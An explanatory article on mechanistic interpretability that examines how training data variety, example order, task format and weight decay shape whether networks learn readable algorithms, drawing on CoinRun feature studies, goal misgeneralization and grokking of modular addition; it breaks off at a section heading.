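# Choosing training distributions to make learned algorithms more interpretable

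## Learned algorithms, how they are read, and what training can change

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Its designers specify the form of a calculation and a procedure for adjusting it, and training uses that procedure to fit the calculation to the examples. The result is a learned algorithm, the procedure by which the trained network turns inputs into outputs, and often nobody understands it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out such algorithms by examining the network's insides. Its methods usually start from a network already trained purely for performance. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that this may be a poor approach for anyone who wants a network to be both readable and capable, and that readability could be a goal during training. One way to pursue that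 goal is through the training distribution, meaning which examples a network trains on and how often each kind appears.

### Networks and transformers

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers of neurons feed into further layers, and a large network has billions of weights. Training starts from random weights. The computer calculates the loss on a batch of examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers. The ordinary loss depends only on outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss even if they work differently inside.

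Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token itself. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

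*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the token's code and every component's contribution, and a researcher can examine the contributions one by one.

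Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives the current token and each earlier token a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one, and copies the weighted average of their information to the current position. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron, a plain block of neurons) work on one token position at a time. Given "The capital of Italy is", a head might bring information about "Italy" to the last word and an MLP layer might add the fact that Italy's capital is Rome, although in real models many components usually share such work. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and a circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

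### When the examples fit more than one rule

Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the correct answers are 0 and 1 respectively. The rules x and x² both fit these examples with zero loss, so more copies of the same examples would not distinguish them. An example with input 2 would, because x gives 2 and x² gives 4.

If 2 never appears in training, trying it afterwards is an out-of-distribution test, meaning one on a kind of input that the training data did not contain. If the trainer intended x² but the network learned x, then x is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails on inputs where the intended rule still works.

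Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a small visual version of this. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects around, so it had been classifying by position.

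Testing on randomly held-out examples, the usual safeguard in machine learning, could not have caught this, because those examples share the coincidences of the training set. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem outside the laboratory, in a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

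### What a trainer can change

The variety of the training data is the most direct thing to change. The input 2 was useful because it differed from 0 and 1. Under the diversity hypothesis, which extends this idea from rules to features, readable features appear when the training data are varied enough.

The order of the examples can also matter, because each training step starts from the weights produced by earlier examples. The task format, meaning how inputs and outputs are written, can matter too, because the same question can need a different algorithm in a different format. For example, the last digit of a number in base 10 determines whether the number is even, but in base 3 a number is even exactly when the sum of all its digits is even.

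The remaining lever is regularization, which means any pressure on the weights beyond fitting the examples. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Its simplest form adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Sparsity penalties, or hard limits with the same purpose, push as many weights as possible to exactly zero. Regularization belongs with the other three levers, even though it is not a choice of data, because it also affects which algorithm the model learns, as a slightly larger version of the number example shows.

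Take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the answers 0, 1 and 2, and allow any rule of the form ax + bx² + cx³. The rule x fits, but it has company. Every rule

x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

fits too, whatever the value of k, because the extra term is zero at all three inputs. At the input 3 such a rule gives 3 + 6k, which could be anything. A fourth example, input 3 with answer 3, would force k to be zero and leave only x.

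A penalty can select x without new data. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients does so, because x has one and every other rule that fits has at least two. A penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, which is how weight decay works, instead selects (5x + 3x² − x³)/7, which gives 15/7 for the input 3. Its sum is 5/7, the lowest of any rule that fits, compared with 1 for x. Both penalties favour some kind of simplicity, but here only the first selects the rule that a person would call simple. In real networks, weight decay often does help a general rule win out over memorised answers, sometimes long after the network has fitted its training examples, a delay known as grokking.

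### Interpretable, generalizing, faithful

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Similarly, an algorithm is interpretable if a person can state how it works and predict what it will do on new inputs. It generalizes if it gives correct answers on inputs outside the training data. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the network produces its output.

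Readability, predictability and generalization are distinct properties that are easily confused. A lookup table is about as readable as a procedure can be, since it only finds the input and returns the stored answer. Its behavior is also easy to predict, but it does not generalize at all, because it has nothing to return for an input it does not contain. A network, on the other hand, can generalize perfectly through a rule spread over thousands of neurons, each contributing a little, so that nobody can explain how it works.

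Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check, because a false explanation can predict the outputs correctly. For example, the false explanation that the star-and-moon network sorts pictures by shape would have predicted nearly all of its answers on the ordinary test set.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to what the model did from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is then attached to a model to account for its decisions. The generator's output will sound right, but nothing ties it to what the model did. Some methods meant to show which parts of an input mattered fail even more plainly, since they give the same result after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. *Natural Language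 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the lesson that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the result of such a check usually will too.

### Superposition

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because they are densely connected. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that each neuron is linked to thousands of others and that most neurons seem to do many different jobs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

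The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The possible activations of two neurons form a plane, which can hold only two features without interference, because only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three features still fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose one of them is active at strength 1. The activity measures 1 along its own direction and −1/2 along each of the other two, and a function that zeroes negative values removes the −1/2s. But if two features are active together, each measures only 1/2, and later layers get a distorted signal. Superposition therefore causes little distortion for features that rarely occur together and more for common ones. In either case the network is harder to read, because each neuron's activation now depends on at least two of the three features.

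The training data determine how often each feature occurs and which features occur together, so changing the data could in principle change which features share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this idea in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They expected the mixing of features to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the particular geometry would. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which neurons came to mix several meanings even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

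### Ablation and pruning

To find out what a component does for a behaviour, researchers switch it off and see what changes. This is ablation. In practice they replace the component's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many texts. Barez and colleagues give two scores for the result, where "score" is the network's performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (score with the component off) / (score of the intact network)

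sufficiency = (score with everything else off) / (score of the intact network)

If removing the component lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, the component's necessity is two thirds. They also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison, since almost any damage may lower accuracy somewhat.

A less disruptive variant replaces activations from one input with those from another. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This identifies components that carry information about the country. It misses components that determine that the answer should be a city, because they do the same thing in both sentences.

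Pruning ablates components on a large scale until only those needed for a behaviour remain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) attach an on/off switch to each small component and train the switches to minimise both the task loss and the number of components left on. The remaining components are a candidate for the circuit.

These methods can mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that an ablation can show that a component matters but leave several possible explanations of what it does. Other components may also compensate for the loss. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region immediately stopped the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the region soon sang again. A network can also hold information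 that it never uses, so finding a feature inside it does not prove that the feature affects the output.

### How researchers measure readability

There is no agreed scale for how interpretable a network is. The cases below use four measures, each of which misses something different.

- Human ratings of features. People look at the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, and judge whether they have something clear in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields plausible themes for directions chosen arbitrarily. In one experiment on the language model BERT, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. The ratings also leave open whether the feature has any effect on the output.

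- Circuit size. After pruning, researchers count the connections that remain, on the view that a small circuit is easier to follow. Gao and colleagues, who use this as their main number, call it "only a proxy for interpretability". A circuit can be small and still contain neurons that nobody can describe, and its size depends on how the pruning was done and how much loss it allowed.

- Descriptions checked on held-out text. A person or a language model writes a description of when a component activates, and someone else, or another model, uses it to predict activations on text that played no part in writing it. This catches descriptions that fit only a few chosen examples. It covers what sets the component off and says nothing about what the component then does. Held-out text from the same source can also repeat the coincidences of the original, just as the extra star-and-moon pictures did.

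- Prediction of behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose comparing how often people predict the network's output correctly with the explanation and without it. The test is most demanding when the explanation implies a surprising failure and the failure then occurs. Studies with people are expensive, though, and an explanation that is clear to a specialist may be opaque to anyone else. A correct prediction can also come from a wrong account of the inside, if the inputs that would expose the difference are ones that nobody tried.

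## Video-game levels: more varied levels, more readable features

The diversity hypothesis comes from a 2020 study in which Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah examined what an agent had learned by playing a video game. They could find readable features only if the agent had trained on many different levels.

In the game, CoinRun, a character runs to the right, jumps over lava, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had used it to compare how well agents did on training levels and on new ones. A program generates the levels at random, so an experimenter can give an agent a fixed set of levels or an endless supply.

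Hilton and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. The agent was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. The output of one detector across the whole image is called a channel. The network took in a single 64-by-64-pixel frame and produced a probability for each action and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level. After about two billion steps of play, it failed around one level in 200.

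### From channels to coins and buzzsaws

To see which objects affected the value, the researchers used attribution, which divides an output into contributions from the activations in a hidden layer. The obvious method multiplies each activation by the output's slope, which is how much the output changes per unit of that activation. This goes wrong when the slopes change with the activations. For example, if the output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, then it equals 6 and the slopes are 3 and 2. Each activation gets credit for 6, so the contributions add up to 12, twice the output.

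Hilton and colleagues instead used integrated gradients, which averages each slope while all the activations grow in proportion from zero to their actual values:

contribution of an activation = its value × its average slope along the way

In the example, the average slopes are 1.5 and 1, so each activation's contribution is 3 and the total is correct. In general, the contributions add up to the output minus the output when all activations are zero.

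This still leaves thousands of numbers per frame. The researchers put the contributions from a few thousand frames into a table, with a row for each image position and a column for each channel. They listed negative contributions separately as positive numbers. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table by the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. One of the smaller tables describes a handful of features as combinations of channels, and the other gives each feature's strength at each position. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels. To name them, the researchers looked at the image patches that activated each one most strongly. One feature's patches showed coins, another's buzzsaws, and another's enemies moving left.

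The features helped explain some odd errors. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame, because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

### The hypothesis and the layer that detects objects

Nearly all the readable features were in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which locates objects. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, but it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules of movement. The earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour configurations, and the later ones contained mixtures of object combinations that the researchers could not decipher.

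Their diversity hypothesis is an "if and only if" claim about each level of abstraction, such as visual patterns or objects. A network tends to develop interpretable features at a level if the training distribution has enough variety there, and only if it does. They gave a separate reason for each direction:

- *Only if*: a feature has to be fairly general before a person can interpret it. Without enough variety, training gives the network no incentive to develop general features, since memorising works just as well.
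- *If*: they did not mean this strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. They expected it to hold very often in practice, on the view that lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization.

The match between the readable layer and the level of abstraction at which the game is randomized is suggestive, but it is only one match in one game, and the researchers noticed it before they formed the hypothesis. The architecture also contributed, because they had cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. The cut did not noticeably hurt performance.

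### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test this more directly, the team trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two of the researchers then rated eight features per agent, without being told how many levels the agent had been trained on. They rated whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

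| Training levels | New levels completed (run 1 / run 2) | Rated interpretable by rater 1 (run 1 / run 2) | Rated interpretable by rater 2 (run 1 / run 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% / 64.1% | 52.5% / 15% | 8.75% / 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.0% / 67.6% | 22.5% / 13.75% | 8.75% / 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.9% / 73.5% | 11.25% / 15% | 10% / 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 89.9% / 90.4% | 45% / 23.75% | 26.25% / 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% / 97.4% | 90% / 53.75% | 56.25% / 72.5% |
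| 30,000 | 98.7% / 98.9% | 75% / 90% | 90% / 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% / 99.4% | 91.25% / 96.25% | 70% / 77.5% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the extra variety barely reduced training performance. The average of the four interpretability ratings falls from 20% at 100 levels to 13% at 300, then climbs to about 84% at 30,000 and stays there. The early fall comes from a single score, rater 1's judgment that 52.5% of the features in one of the 100-level agents were interpretable. Rater 2 put the figure for the same agent at 8.75%. Because the raters can disagree this much, the small differences in the table mean little, but the rise between 1,000 and 30,000 levels appears for both raters and in both runs.

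An agent trained on 100 levels also differed internally. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind this rise focused on irrelevant background objects.

Hilton and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which favours whatever trend had appeared by then. The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

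### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To check that the agent used its features, which ratings cannot show, the researchers edited the weights of the main agent, which had trained on an unlimited supply of levels. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature and a is the list of channel activations at one position, the edit makes the next layer receive

a − (a·v / |v|²) v

which is a with its buzzsaw component removed. Over 10,000 levels, failures from hitting buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Failures from left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%, and the other kinds did not increase. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised failures from right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

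This is good evidence that the buzzsaw feature detects buzzsaws, but the network must have other ways of detecting them that the readable features don't capture. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible and left the network intact, the agent hit them in 32.2% of levels. Editing the network therefore produced only about 39% of the increase in collisions that real blindness to buzzsaws would cause, and repeating the edit never raised that share beyond roughly 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. Hilton and colleagues also worried that hard-to-interpret features might persist even when the training data are diverse. In that case, a high share of readable features among the eight most prominent ones would be weak evidence about the rest.

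The study includes no such edits for the agents trained on fewer levels. They would have usefully supplemented the ratings, because counting collisions requires no judgement about what looks sensible.

### Readable, or only general?

Training on more levels improved both generalization and readability, so the experiment cannot show that variety affects readability directly. Hilton and colleagues propose only an indirect effect, in which variety leads to general features and general features are easier to read. One way to test this would be to improve generalization without adding levels, for instance through regularization, and see whether the ratings also rise.

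When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on new levels rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average interpretability rating fell slightly. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of new levels, but raters could interpret only 35% of their features on average. If generalization makes features readable, it may do so only when it is nearly complete, but the ratings are too noisy to settle this.

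The rating criteria make the problem worse. A feature could lose marks for using background objects, on the grounds that they should not affect the value. But "this background shape means that the coin is 40 steps away" would be a readable rule, even though it would be a bad one on new levels. Some of the measured link between generalization and readability may therefore come from the scoring.

Adding lower-level visual variety did not help either. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular neurons, a technique called feature visualization, and got featureless clouds of colour. They retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects and also added noise to the frames, but the clouds remained. They attributed this to CoinRun requiring so little visual skill that small configurations of pixels still suffice as shortcuts, and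 said that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Unless those requirements can be measured beforehand, one can explain any failure of added variety by saying that the task did not require the network to deal with it.

### When the coin moves

A readable coin feature may not mean that the agent is trying to reach the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained their own agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value, which depended mainly on how near the end was. They also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues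 had published, and it ignored the moved coins too, although the test used a slightly different version of the game.

Hilton and colleagues had already explained why attribution can mislead here. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both options give the same outputs on ordinary levels, but the coin appears much more important in the second.

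Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, and it could then handle coins anywhere. This suggests that "diverse at a given level of abstraction" is too coarse a condition. The original training levels varied in their layout of objects, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so adding more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two.

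### Later tests

Few studies have directly tested the hypothesis since 2020, and no one appears to have repeated the CoinRun experiment with properly blinded raters. The reinforcement-learning part of *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability from around the end of 2022, proposes using the CoinRun work to predict the moved-coin failure but contains no project on diversity. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found features for walls and paths in an agent trained on randomly generated mazes, which fits the hypothesis, though the agent still tended to drift to the top right corner. They had no comparison agent trained on fewer mazes, so their result cannot show that variety produced the features.

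Studies of image models are larger but less direct. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that activate a neuron or channel strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, whether the training set had one million images or 400 million. In the two models with the larger training set, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. That could fit a hypothesis about levels of abstraction, but these models also had a different training task, so the data may not be the reason.

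Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people still scored 60% on one model and 54% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Instead, they asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, a conventional image classifier scored 86, and four broadly trained models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. This counts against the idea that broader training always gives more readable features. But the training methods differed along with the data, and all these models had far more varied data than a 100-level CoinRun agent. The results could mean that extra variety stops helping after some point, as it did for the CoinRun ratings beyond 30,000 levels.

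In transformers, more varied training data may even make single neurons less informative. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that the information needed to reconstruct a rule spread over more neurons as data diversity increased.

The most controlled evidence comes from much smaller networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress 10,000 features into as few as two neurons and then reconstruct them. In one comparison, they kept the network at two neurons and changed only the number of training examples. With many examples, the network represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. With few, the features looked randomly scattered, but the training examples formed a neat polygon because the network had memorised them individually.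 Only in the middle range were both the features and the examples messy. At least in this toy setting, a network that does not generalise can still be easy to read if the researcher looks for stored examples. The CoinRun raters were looking for objects, so they could have missed a similar order in the agents that had memorised their levels.

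## Modular addition: how weight decay and the share of data favour a general rule

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With p = 113, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so there are only p² possible sums. An experimenter can train a network on any share of them and test it on the others, which is far more control than CoinRun allowed. The network can fit the training sums by storing the answers or by learning a rule, but only a rule gives the right answers to the other sums.

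Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind for addition, division and other operations, mostly modulo 97. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table reached close to perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They called this late jump grokking. It typically happened when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, the two accuracies rose closer together in time.

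In these experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed on one operation, compared with most other changes to training. But neither more data nor weight decay helped with every operation. For x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when it groks addition. They trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 sums, with a weight decay of 1. From its weights and activations, they found that it represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation:

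1. The network's stored code for each number turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.

2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

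   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

   A sum above 112 simply goes past a full turn, so the remainder needs no separate step.

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate

   cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

   This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

For 50 + 80 with k = 1, the correct answer, 17, gives a + b − c = 113, which is a full turn and scores 1. The wrong answer 18 gives 112/113 of a turn and scores 0.9985. The gap is only 0.0015, and since the loss depends on the gaps between scores, the network would need to multiply this gap by thousands to give the correct answer a high probability.

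A higher frequency lowers the scores of the nearest wrong answers but can raise those of others further away. With k = 14, the answer 18 scores only 0.71, but 9 and 25 score 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, however, 9 and 25 score −0.99. Adding the scores from several frequencies works because only the right answer gets the top score from all of them. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

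### Removing the frequencies, and everything else

Nanda and colleagues ran ablations to test whether the periodic patterns in the weights were a by-product of some other algorithm. When they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss sharply. Blocking the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the MLP neurons affect the output raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

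This is much stronger evidence than the CoinRun edits, where removing the buzzsaw feature had less than half the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. Here the readable part accounts for essentially all of the network's performance, and the rest slightly harms it.

The account is less complete for individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in one frequency, but the other 79 did not. Replacing the 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

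Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a possible explanation for two-layer networks. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and their initial strength and alignment determine which one comes to dominate. A trainer can therefore predict the kind of algorithm a network will learn, but not details such as its frequencies.

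### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to follow its growth. One measure was the loss with only the key frequencies left in, which shows how good the new circuit is. Another was the training loss with those frequencies taken out, which shows how well the network does without it. They divided training into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training set:

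- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network fits the training sums without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The loss on held-out sums stays high. But the training loss without the key frequencies rises, so the network increasingly relies on the circuit even for sums that it had memorised. The weights shrink.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers, and the loss on held-out sums suddenly drops.

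The circuit forms gradually, well before the jump in test accuracy. Until cleanup, the remains of the memorised answers add noise on new sums, which hides the circuit.

The ordinary training loss can stay nearly flat while a network learns the general rule. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and examined a period chosen in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000. In all 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8% in this period, while accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90%. The share of the hidden layer's activity that depended only on a + b grew from about 2% to 12%.

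They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training sums. It passed 90% on held-out sums more than 3,000 updates before the original output layer did, so the features were good enough for the task long before that layer was. Their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. The effect may be weaker with standard methods, but anyone who stops training when the loss levels off could still miss the readable algorithm.

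### Why more examples favour the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay drives further change in a network that already answers all its training sums correctly. Such a network can still lower its training loss by raising the right answers' scores, which makes it more confident. This takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If two circuits both fit the data, training can lower the loss and penalty combined by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

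Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule already gives the right answer to new examples, so it needs no extra weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing an answer takes 1 unit of squared weight and the rule takes 2,000 units in total. Memorising then takes less squared weight than the rule with 1,000 examples, but more with 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point, here 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both algorithms, so the crossover stays where it was. On this theory, the amount of data determines which algorithm the network ends up using, and the strength of weight decay affects only how quickly it gets there.

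Grokking also requires the general rule to be slower to learn than memorisation, since otherwise the network would never memorise. In a simulation of two competing lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs, accuracy jumped late only when the first table was both more efficient and slower to learn. It is still unclear why general circuits are slower to learn in real networks.

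The main claim was tested on modular addition. Networks trained on random answers, which have no rule to find and can only be memorised, needed larger weights to reach a given score as the number of examples grew, while networks that used the Fourier rule did not. The weight size needed varied a good deal between random starts, so the critical dataset size is better thought of as a range than as a single number.

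### Below the critical size

The theory predicts that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they got every sum right, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They called this ungrokking and also found it on other tasks.

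Neural networks usually forget when new examples overwrite old knowledge. Here the researchers only removed examples, and every remaining one still agreed with the rule. A good training distribution may therefore not be enough to produce a readable algorithm if a later stage of training uses a narrower one. The experiment continued until the networks had settled, so a short later stage might do little damage.

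Close to the critical size, neither algorithm should have a clear advantage. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended up with clearly intermediate accuracy, including one that settled at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. This result supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for intermediate outcomes but did not require them.

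### How much data is enough?

Nanda and colleagues trained networks with p = 113 and a weight decay of 1. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the sums did not generalize within 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized without a delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) similarly puts the critical share at about 25%, or roughly 3,200 sums.

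Varma and colleagues estimate that the critical size is below 1,500 sums, less than 12% of the total. This is the point where weight decay starts to favour the general rule, however long the network takes to learn it. In practice, a network needs about 25% of the sums, and this threshold is the more useful guide for a trainer with a limited budget.

Neither figure carries over to other values of p. With p = 401, Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalization from 20% of the sums and none from 10%, even though 10% is about 16,000 sums, four times as many as were enough for p = 113. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which uses p = 97, trains on only 20% of the sums because larger shares removed the delay in its set-up.

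### Too little and too much weight decay

Liu and colleagues give a simple argument for how weight decay affects the waiting time. In their account, a network that has memorised its examples has weights that are too large to generalize. With the training error near zero, weight decay is the main force left, and it shrinks the weights exponentially:

size after time t = starting size × e^(−γt)

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. The time needed to reach a size at which the network generalizes is therefore

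t = ln(starting size / required size) / γ

which halves when γ doubles. For addition modulo 113, this inverse relation held roughly across a hundredfold range.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, looked for the limits of the useful range of weight decay, mainly by training 210 small transformers on half of the sums modulo 97. Below a weight decay of about 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200), almost none of them generalized. Between 0.1 and 2, roughly nine in ten or more did, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose. This 13-fold reduction for a 20-fold increase in weight decay is somewhat less than the inverse relation predicts. At 10, training failed completely, and every attention head had the same pattern.

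The 0.0158 threshold applies to one set-up. Verma's estimates for other architectures ranged from 0.0144 to 0.0511, and a transformer with 85 million weights failed at a weight decay of 1, which worked for small transformers. The way weight decay enters the calculation also matters, according to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), so the same value may have a different effect in another study.

Strong weight decay also seems to increase the risk that a network stops generalizing in long runs. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, and four of them lost their ability to generalize. All five networks with a weight decay of 0.1 kept it, compared with three of five at 1. The groups are too small to establish a trend, but the four failures show that a network that has grokked can later stop generalizing even when its training data don't change.

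Verma's threshold need not contradict the claim that only the amount of data determines which algorithm a network ends up with. A network with very weak weight decay might still learn the general rule, but long after the experiment has ended. A result from Nanda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim. With p = 53 and 30% of the sums, their networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. They suggest that memorising so few sums incurs little penalty, so weight decay must be stronger to favour the rule. On Varma and colleagues' theory, stronger weight decay should only have made the switch faster. Much longer runs at the weaker setting could show which explanation is right.

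### Does a general solution have to be readable?

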